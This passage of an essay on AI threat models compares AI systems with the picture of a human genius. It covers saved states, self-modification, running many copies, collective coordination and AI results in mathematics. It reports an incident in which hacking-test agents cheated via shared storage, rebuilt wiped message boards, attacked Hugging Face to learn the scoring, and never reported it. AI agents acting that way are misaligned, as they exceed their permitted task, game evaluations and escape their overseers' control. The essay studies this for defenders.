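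Sumner relied on such files. The model turned its planning discussion with him into a guide, and other instances compiled a table of how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Every instance that converted a file could consult both. An analyst who pictures a schemer with a good memory will miss that the knowledge survives after the instance that acquired it has stopped. But files can be wrong or incomplete, and the agent has to find the right one at the right moment. They also give investigators much better evidence than a conspirator's memory would.

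### Saving, restoring and editing a system

Sotala describes an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman for keeping an upload fresh. The operators save the upload when it is rested and keen to work. Once it gets tired, they delete it and restart from the saved version, which no employer can do with a human genius.

Language models have a simpler version of the same ability. The weights don't change while a model works, so the main difference between one moment of a session and another is the text so far. Anyone who controls the session can save that text, return to it later, and have the model continue differently from there. The model might try twenty approaches to a programming problem, each starting from the same partly finished program.

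Restoring an agent to an earlier point doesn't undo what it did to the outside world. If it offended someone in an email, the recipient will still remember. Restoring files can also destroy work. Two minutes into the full conversion of Bun, several instances began disrupting one another by using commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes in the files they shared. Sumner had to forbid those commands.

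Saved states make an AI stronger than the human-genius picture suggests when a failed attempt barely sets it back and leaves no trace, as when it works on a private copy of the target's software. They help much less against a live target, which may notice the first failure. Investigators can already rerun a test on many copies of a model, and saved states also let them restore an agent to the point just before it misbehaved.

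Sotala imagines a digital mind that modifies itself by making thousands of copies, changing each one slightly, testing them all and keeping those that improve. Better algorithms alone could bring large gains. He cites a report to the US president on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This shows that software can improve without new chips, though it doesn't show that a mind would be as easy to improve as a program for one mathematical problem.

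Developers already modify language models by training them further, and they can adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. An instance doing ordinary work usually can't change its own weights because it has no access to them. With access and enough computing power, it could in principle use its developer's methods on itself.

Nobody can read a large model's weights as an engineer reads a blueprint. In practice, developers modify a model by training it and then testing the result, and a change that improves one ability may damage another. Sotala recognised that most of software's advantages, apart from those of hardware and copying, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He considered the possibility that intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, which might make improvement difficult and slow.

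A system that edits its own motivation also risks undermining its goals. In Sotala's example, an upload that is afraid of its friends dying edits itself to believe they will live forever. It feels better, but it no longer has any reason to protect them. A system that cares about its present goals would therefore have reason to be cautious about editing itself, and a threat model shouldn't assume that self-modification is quick or safe for the system.

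### What present systems lack

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of a million tokens is large by present standards, but assuming an average of ten tokens per line of code, the old version of Bun would fill it more than five times over, so no instance could have read the whole program at once. Sumner's instances worked on separate files and used the shared guides to stay consistent. When a long session fills the window, the agent has to drop or summarise earlier material, and the detail it loses may matter later.

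Sotala noted in a later paper that human working memory differs from a computer's memory chips, and that someone who simulated a brain couldn't enlarge its working memory just by adding chips. People with better working memory may just be better at telling relevant information from irrelevant. Language models have a similar problem when they fail to use a fact they need, even though it is in their context window.

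Models also learn little from experience after release. After a year at a company, an employee knows which colleague to ask and which old system often fails. A model can keep notes, but it begins each session with the same weights and has to read the notes again. METR likens its human experts to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and warns that someone familiar with the work might finish much sooner. An agent that enters a company's network is like a new hire, and may stay that way much longer than a person would.

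Each step also costs money. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, an instance that writes 100 tokens a second costs $9 an hour, plus the cost of repeatedly processing a long context. Failures raise the cost further, since an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average for each success, plus some way to tell which attempt succeeded. Because an AI plots on chips that someone else owns and pays for, unexplained computing costs are a warning sign that wouldn't exist for a human genius, who can plot for free.

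Software's clearest weakness is in physical work. Robots under AI control are still clumsy at many jobs that people do without thinking, such as handling unfamiliar objects in a cluttered room. A human genius could walk into a laboratory and start work, but a language model would need suitable machines or people willing to follow its instructions, and either gives defenders something to control. Analysts who imagine a person often overlook this need because they take the ability to do physical work for granted.

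### How quickly expertise can grow

Some critics argue that superintelligence would soon run into limits on prediction. Small errors grow over time, so looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurements and computing power. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* tests this argument against research on human experts.

Experts usually recognise a situation and know what to do without comparing every option. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The room was too hot and too quiet, and the water had little effect. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. His experience had taught him how ordinary kitchen fires behave, and this one was behaving differently.

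People acquire this kind of skill only when they get good feedback and the subject is predictable enough to learn. Weather forecasting and chess meet these conditions, but stockbroking and intelligence analysis don't. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right, and the next case may be different. Thinking 30 times faster wouldn't solve either problem, so threat modellers shouldn't assume that a system will master international politics in an afternoon just because it mastered chess in one.

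Sotala nevertheless found several reasons to expect large gains. Feedback needn't come from live experience. Chess players learn a lot by guessing the next move in a grandmaster's published game and then looking it up, and AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. He thought an AI could master mathematics and software security in a similar way, with little need for the outside world, and could test its predictions about people against the huge record of online conversation. This last suggestion is weaker, because to influence people, an AI would need to know how they would respond to things other than what was actually said to them, which the record doesn't show.

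The limits on prediction may also be somewhat above human performance. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. The best amateurs probably didn't consider vastly more factors. Sotala concluded that modest improvements in method could extend a forecaster's range considerably. The comparison shows that ordinary forecasters could improve, but not how far any forecaster could surpass the best ones.

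He thought no system could predict enough to plan for every contingency in advance, as the fictional genius does. But he thought an AI might adapt to surprises faster than its human opponents, much as a chess master wins without having worked out the whole game at the first move. He concluded that nobody could rule out a rapid rise in real-world ability. A defender who changes the company's network halfway through an attack may ruin a fixed plan, but an adaptive attacker could have a new one within minutes. If the new plan requires a machine part that takes three weeks to make, the defender has that long to discover the plan.

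## One mastermind or many copies working at once

Speed and exact memory would help even a single system, but whoever has the weights can also run many copies at once. Threat models tend to feature either a mastermind, a single system that outthinks everyone and works out the whole plan itself, or a large population of instances that together do the work of an organisation. In the second case, no instance has to be more capable than a good employee. The human-genius picture leads people to imagine the mastermind, because a person has one body and one train of thought.

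A defender who expects a mastermind will watch for signs of extraordinary intelligence and may overlook a population of copies that becomes dangerous before any such signs appear. But the copies have to coordinate with one another, so an analyst who treats a million of them as one perfectly unified mind will overestimate them.

### How many copies the training hardware can run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer finishes training with enough hardware to run a great many copies. This formula gives a rough number:

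copies = training compute / (training time × compute per second of one copy)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Dividing it by the training time gives the number of operations the hardware performed each second. Dividing that by the number of operations one copy needs each second gives the number of copies the hardware could run at once.

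Suppose training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, the model needs 10¹² FLOP to produce a token, and each copy writes 10 tokens a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. One copy needs 10¹³ operations a second, so the same hardware could run about 5.8 million copies at once.

Chips usually do less useful arithmetic when they generate text than when they train a model, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the same hardware would run about 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second, which is about three times as fast as a person speaks. If each copy wrote 100 tokens a second, the hardware could run only about a tenth as many, so combining the largest number of copies with the highest speed would overstate what the hardware can do.

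The researcher Carl Shulman also points out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023) that software can be copied freely, but the amount of hardware depends on how much someone spends on it. A developer also has other uses for its chips, such as training a larger model. At the price of $25 per million tokens assumed earlier, 580,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second would cost about $12.5 million a day. A developer that owns its chips would pay less, but a system that had escaped to rented servers would have to find the money. The formula is therefore a much better estimate of how many copies a developer could run than of how many an escaped system could.

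The largest population a developer has publicly described is smaller, but already the size of a big organisation. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That figure excludes instances working for customers.

### Why numbers might be enough

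Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He imagined a system that could do anything a person working remotely could do, and no more. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running a copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The computation used for training would then be enough for about 300 million years of work, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

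That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would have reason to fear that population even if each member were only as clever as a good engineer.

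Karnofsky arrived at roughly 50 times as many copies as the example above. He assumed a training run 2,000 times as large, but each of his copies needs 10 times as much computing power and runs for a year instead of 100 days. The size of the population depends heavily on such assumptions. The argument also assumes that the copies would survive an attempt to switch them off. Karnofsky suggested that they could recruit people to rent servers for them, or make a company's own servers appear to be doing normal work, though defenders would have a chance to notice either plan.

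Karnofsky also asked readers to assume that the AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and deferred the question of why they would. His argument therefore describes what a united population of AIs could do, but gives no reason to expect them to be united. Readers raised this objection, and one pointed out that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might end their co-operation. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but thought that AIs developed by very similar processes had a reasonable chance of sharing many goals.

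### One leading project or a broad economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and that the gains would stay inside the system. A small project could then gain an overwhelming lead before anyone reacted. He cited human evolution as a precedent, because fairly modest changes to the brain had given people an enormous advantage over chimpanzees.

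Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations by different people and firms. A project that trades with others and borrows their ideas will tend to outgrow one that makes everything for itself. Farming and industry had both made economies grow much faster without giving one small team control of the world. He expected AI to do the same, with many projects growing together and the leader only modestly ahead.

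If Yudkowsky is right, safety depends on controlling one project before it gets far ahead of the others. On Hanson's view, rivals with comparable AI can resist any single attacker, but shutting down one laboratory won't remove the danger.

Events so far partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have stayed close to the leader, as Hanson would expect. But AI is also doing more of the work of building AI, the process that concerned Yudkowsky. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic measured this from its own work records and says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work.

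A broad economy might also contain fewer independent decision-makers than it seems to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, told Rodriguez in an interview that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of one to three top systems, which he described as "basically 10 minds". He counted models rather than instances because he assumed that copies of the same model would have the same goals.

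### The firm made of copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, takes this assumption furthest. Patel thinks people underestimate AI because they ask how smart one model will be and forget what a company could do with digital workers. He is writing about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and is only 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

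A company with one AI as good as its best engineer could run a million copies of it, or copy a successful small team and give each copy a different project. Copying would change management even more. The chief executive of Google can't read every customer's message or check every change to the company's software, but copies of an AI chief executive could. Patel concludes that such a firm would not have the principal-agent problem, where employees pursue their own interests or lack the judgement to pursue their employer's.

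A central system would also create specialised copies and then absorb what they learned through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Automated firms could also evolve, because each could copy itself whole and the market would select the best versions. Companies today can't reproduce their culture in a new company because they are made of people.

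Even so, Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and it needs profits and losses to correct them. He adds that the principal-agent problem between the firm and its owners could get worse, since the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. This matters for threat models because, if an automated firm did become perfectly united, the people who were supposed to control it would be on the outside.

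The merging is the most speculative part of the essay. Current models' weights stay fixed while the instances work, so the instances send one another text and files, much as employees do, and can misunderstand one another and lose track of things.

### What would make many copies one actor

Copies with the same weights have the same skills and tendencies, but their instructions give them different jobs. If one instance negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, they work against each other. Each also sees different information, so after a few hours of work two instances may have very different views of the same situation.

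Instances with a common goal can act alike without communicating. If a thousand of them meet the same obstacle, many may choose the same way around it because they reason alike from similar information. An investigator might mistake this for a conspiracy. But instances need to communicate to divide up work, pass on a discovery or wait for one another. A population most closely resembles a single actor when its members share a goal, can communicate and tend to make the same decisions.

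### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much of this can arise unplanned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and meant to isolate them from one another. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its targets can't be broken by the permitted method. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages in a shared storage system.

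About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for information about how the test would be scored.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Agents could therefore join without having the same weights as the majority. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, so shared weights weren't enough to make an agent join. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Their readiness to help one another may have come from that training, and other models might not show it.

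After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, new agents created two more within about a day of starting work. The agent that set up the larger board did not know about the other. Two agents later thought of personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently independently. Copies that make similar decisions can therefore rebuild a method of working together after a defender has erased every trace of it.

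Some agents became managers. The founder of the main board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while the newcomer was active. Other agents passed parts of this work on, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer. But other agents found the way into Hugging Face and coordinated the attack, so the newcomer was not a mastermind. It seems to have lost interest when the attack did not help its own project.

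Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. They usually carried on, and some justified it by saying that the others were already doing it.

### Copies at cross purposes

The agents co-operated more generously than most strangers would. Some ran experiments that might help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. They also developed rules for sharing equipment that let an agent veto a plan or ask others to wait.

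But these rules often failed. Many agents ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its instructions. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published the keys needed to check the signatures. At least one agent accepted a signed message without checking it.

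The agents' interests also diverged. The agent that proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before finishing its own task, because it judged the risk to its result too high. Others had to be talked into taking part, sometimes under heavy pressure. One agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying this would be social engineering (tricking or pressuring a person into giving access), and the agent that had suggested it obeyed.

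These disputes are hard to reconcile with Patel's prediction of a firm without miscommunication or conflicting interests. The incident doesn't refute him, because he was writing about more capable systems with better ways to share what they know. But it does give analysts a reason not to assume that today's agents co-operate perfectly.

The agents shared their largest mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways around this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents would have received full marks for simply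 submitting their answers.

Copies are poor at catching one another's mistakes because they share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. The chance that ten reviewers all miss it is one in ten billion if they make their mistakes independently, but still 10% if they all have the same blind spot. The agents did correct some errors, such as one agent's wrong prediction of when their environments would next restart. They could see that the prediction had failed, whereas scoring took place only after an agent had finished and shut down.

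### When extra copies help

Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, which also limits what an attacker gains by running many of them. If each attempt at a step has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 copies have an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. But if the model can't do the step at all, all 100 will fail. In METR's tests, a GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths, and running more copies would not have helped with those tasks.

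Extra copies are most useful when they can work on separate parts of a problem and recognise a good result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they closed 97% of the measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

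The result shows that a group of agents can do useful research, but not how much more a group can do than a single agent. Each agent worked for about 89 hours on average, and the report gives no result for one agent working alone for 800 hours. Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own model, using a problem whose results were easy to measure.

The Hugging Face incident offers better evidence that a group can do something its members can't. Each agent had stopped by the time its work was scored, so it couldn't observe the scoring. A group could learn something about the scoring if one agent arranged for information to reach the others after it had finished. Wijk and colleagues judged that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results. A threat model based only on tests of single instances could miss such abilities.

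### What changes for a defender

After an attack by people, investigators look for whoever planned it. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent suggested looking for access, another found it, others extended it, and hundreds joined in once it worked. Questioning any one of them would have revealed only part of what happened. The agents also showed no single motive in their reasoning. In a sample of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, nearly all showed interest in how the scorer worked, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the group.

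Losing its main coordinators slowed the attack but didn't end it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and activity fell sharply. The remaining agents kept some access until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and another set of agents later rediscovered the message board. A defender therefore needs to stop the agents and also cut off what they share, such as passwords, servers and communication channels.

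Many copies also produce far more behaviour to observe than one careful schemer does. According to Mint, a monitoring system checks every action of the agents on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect. In August the system examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system looks at completed work and flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, of which people see about 50.

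The evidence may exist without any person reading it. Each action can also look harmless when a monitor judges it in isolation. Anthropic says it designed its system to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but its published figures don't show how often the system catches either.

Wijk and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The model made errors they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Since instances of the same model had joined the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. Using monitors built on different models,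 or having people check a random sample, would reduce this risk.

Police often learn of a human conspiracy because a member talks. None of the agents in the records reported the attack to a person, and a search found only three to six that considered raising an alarm about such behaviour. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task. Others wrote that they had no way to reach anyone, but none of them looked for a way. Developers could give every agent a channel for reporting misconduct, train agents to use it, and test whether they do so when hundreds of their copies are already taking part in the misconduct.

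## Whether a dangerous system would need flashes of insight

Many copies can do a great deal of work, but people associate genius more with sudden ideas than with work. An insight is a new idea that reorganises a problem so that a hard question becomes easy. A well-known puzzle shows how insight differs from other ways of making progress. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A solver could search by trying one arrangement after another, and would need persistence to continue after a thousand failures. The insight is to look at the colours. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. A solver who remembered the colour trick from another puzzle could find the answer by recombination, which means putting known methods together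 in a new way.

The human-genius picture can lead people to assume that an AI becomes dangerous only once it has ideas no human could have. Some threat models depend on such ideas because the AI wins by discovering unknown physics or inventing a technology nobody foresaw. Others involve stealing passwords, exploiting familiar kinds of software fault and committing ordinary fraud. Criminals already do all of these things, and an AI could do more harm by working faster, for longer and against more targets.

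The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. The test measures sustained execution rather than originality. Suppose an agent has to get every step right the first time. If it is 90% reliable at each step, it will complete all 32 steps only 3% of the time. That rises to 19% at 95% reliability and 72% at 99%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a system much more dangerous, even if it becomes no more original.

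Work on known mathematics shows how quickly AI is getting better at execution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic announced the result in September 2026, and by November its researchers could do the same job in 30 hours. The agents didn't have to discover the proof, which has been known since the 1990s. The startup Axiom Math translated another huge body of work and says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. An AI system that checked software as thoroughly could find faults that experts had overlooked.

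### Deep Blue and moves that look inspired

In 1979 Hofstadter, who later objected to Yudkowsky's diagram, speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second. In the second game it passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that strengthened its position. The move looked like insight to Kasparov, who suspected that a human had intervened, but Deep Blue had found it by search. According to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), the match set off a debate about whether the machine was truly intelligent, and the answer at the time was mostly no, even though it had won.

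Deep Blue relied partly on human insight, since grandmasters helped IBM's engineers prepare its openings and refine how it judged positions. Chess also suits search unusually well, because a computer can try out moves without consequences and the rules determine who has won.

Search can also lead to ideas that are new to people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, on self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. He describes it as millions of "micro discoveries" that eventually add up to new ideas, and he considers AlphaGo's move 37 a clear case of creativity. On his account, what looks like a flash of insight may result from a very long search.

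### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test, because there are too many possible arguments to try them all. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought nobody could do much better than a carefully spaced grid. The model found a better arrangement after writing hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?* describes the result as a surprising recombination of existing ideas by a system that was patient, broad and tireless.

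A success like this doesn't show how often models fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 conjectures, which were all open in August 2026. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, had picked the ones he found most difficult and interesting. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and had one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts, many with larger budgets. The computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000.

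One of the five was the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which holds that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a certain size. Astra's proof is short, and Bloom finds it elegant. It counts certain orderings of the network's points and shows that a network missing one of these patterns would have too few such orderings. Counting the same thing in two ways is an old technique, but nobody had settled the conjecture with it in more than 60 years.

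It is hard to say whether this counts as insight or recombination. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts will need time to tell new ideas from repackaged ones. A threat model doesn't have to settle the question. If a system finds a way into a network after experts have missed it for years, the defender is no safer if the method is familiar than if it is new.

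People can also miss an answer because they believe it doesn't exist. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that AI found even though an influential 1996 paper had asserted that it could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A system that keeps looking where experts have stopped may succeed without being cleverer than they are.

OpenAI published a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026, consisting of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and it sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. That figure is rough because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of those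 may be wrong.

Much of the release still needs checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others. A Cornell mathematician told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to turn up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will prove correct or fixable but worries about those without Lean proofs.

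By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks Bloom's 68 conjectures, listed 17 as solved, many of them through OpenAI's manuscripts. An analyst who had taken the August failures as a lasting limit would have been wrong within two months.

### What a hundred attempts are worth

Independent attempts add up quickly, as with the 100 copies in the earlier example. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

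1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average over many targets. One target in ten has a fault that the system finds on 10% of its attempts, and the system can't break into the other nine. If it makes 100 attempts on one target chosen at random, its chance of success is only about 10%, because it will almost certainly succeed if the target has the fault but can't otherwise. If it tries 100 different targets once each, it still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Repetition therefore helps a system that can accept any target much more than one that has to break into a particular laboratory.

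Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures show this kind of correlation. Across the 61 conjectures that it tried more than once, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would probably have been spread over about a dozen conjectures. Instead, Astra solved one conjecture on all six attempts and another on all four, and failed on all 172 attempts at 56 others.

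Epoch AI had seen something similar with weaker models on an earlier set of 290 mathematics problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined more than 100 runs, most by models up to and including GPT-5. Together, the runs solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch AI expected that share to level off below 70% with further runs. Newer models have since passed 70%, so analysts should repeat such estimates whenever a stronger model appears.

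The calculation also leaves out the financial cost of each attempt and the risk of getting caught. Epoch AI's fixed-budget run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution, and the full set of attempts cost more than $44,000 for each conjecture solved. If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4% chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out, the overall chance of success can't exceed 20%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

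Finally, the attacker has to recognise a success. Suppose one of 100 answers is right, and a check accepts the right answer along with a tenth of the wrong ones. The attacker still has to try about 11 candidates to find the one that works. This is a minor obstacle for passwords, because trying all 11 takes seconds, but a serious one if testing each candidate takes months of laboratory work.

Lean makes checking mathematical proofs far faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Human review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

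A Lean check covers only the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but people who want to understand or reuse the argument can't assume the paper explains the proof the computer checked.

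### Problems that may need new concepts

Some problems may be impossible to solve without new concepts, however long a system works on them. Nobody could have predicted nuclear fission by doing more calculations with Newton's laws, because physicists first needed experiments on atoms and new ideas to explain the results. Astra's 172 failures may have happened because the remaining conjectures need new concepts, because the budget was too small, or because Astra found arguments it could not translate into Lean. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

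In October 2026 OpenAI also claimed to have proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe elementary particles. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who knows the subject, looked through the 1,147-page manuscript when it became public. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he writes that he sees "little in the way of the new ideas that will be necessary". His post is a hostile first reaction, not a full review.

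Originality may also lie in choosing the question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures how well a system solves problems, whereas in much of mathematics finding the right problem is harder. Models may be able to do some of this too. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October release, because they were too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

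Disputes over credit make it harder to judge how original AI systems are. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery is much weaker evidence that Claude can come up with new ideas.

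Mathematicians have raised similar complaints. Two working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's announcement of a result in group theory seemed to overlook two recent papers that had already advanced the problem. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had only found existing papers that contained the answers.

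A system that borrows its ideas can still be dangerous. An attacker who learns of a software fault from a forgotten paper gains as much as one who discovers it independently. Analysts who wait for signs of brilliance will therefore underestimate the risk from attacks that use known steps, especially where attempts take little effort and the attacker can tell at once whether they worked. Break-ins at companies with badly maintained computer systems are an example.

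Analysts who assume the AI is brilliant make the opposite mistake when a plan depends on science nobody has done yet. They credit the AI with a discovery that may not be possible, and often leave out the experiments needed to make it. A weapon based on new physics would probably require special equipment and many failed trials, which would give defenders something to look for.

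## The objection that smart people do not rule the world

A system with brilliant ideas would still need some way to turn them into power, and many brilliant people never manage that. Critics of AI takeover scenarios have built an objection on this observation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Among people, extreme intelligence rarely brings extreme power.
2. Power comes from legitimacy (other people's acceptance that someone has the right to give orders), trust, ambition and luck.
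3. Developers are making AI intelligent in the sense in which a physicist is intelligent.
4. Superintelligence therefore does not imply power.

The objection is that few human geniuses have ruled anything, so there is less reason to fear that a superintelligence would. This assumes that a superintelligence would resemble a human genius. If it would differ in ways that affect power, the careers of geniuses could lead people to underestimate it.

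### How the versions differ

Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence*, the text of a web conference talk, asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was far more intelligent than the cat but couldn't talk it into anything, and an AI on a server would likewise depend on talking people into acting for it. Cegłowski added that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out emus that were damaging farms. To show that intelligence need not come with ambition, he described a brilliant roommate who spent his days playing video games. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revisited the talk.

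The animal examples support the objection less than they seem to, because one side can fail at a particular task and still have far more power overall. Hawking would have asked someone else to catch the cat, and his ability to get help shows more about his power than his ability to persuade cats. The emus survived a campaign that the army could abandon without losing much, but Australians still decided how to use the land.

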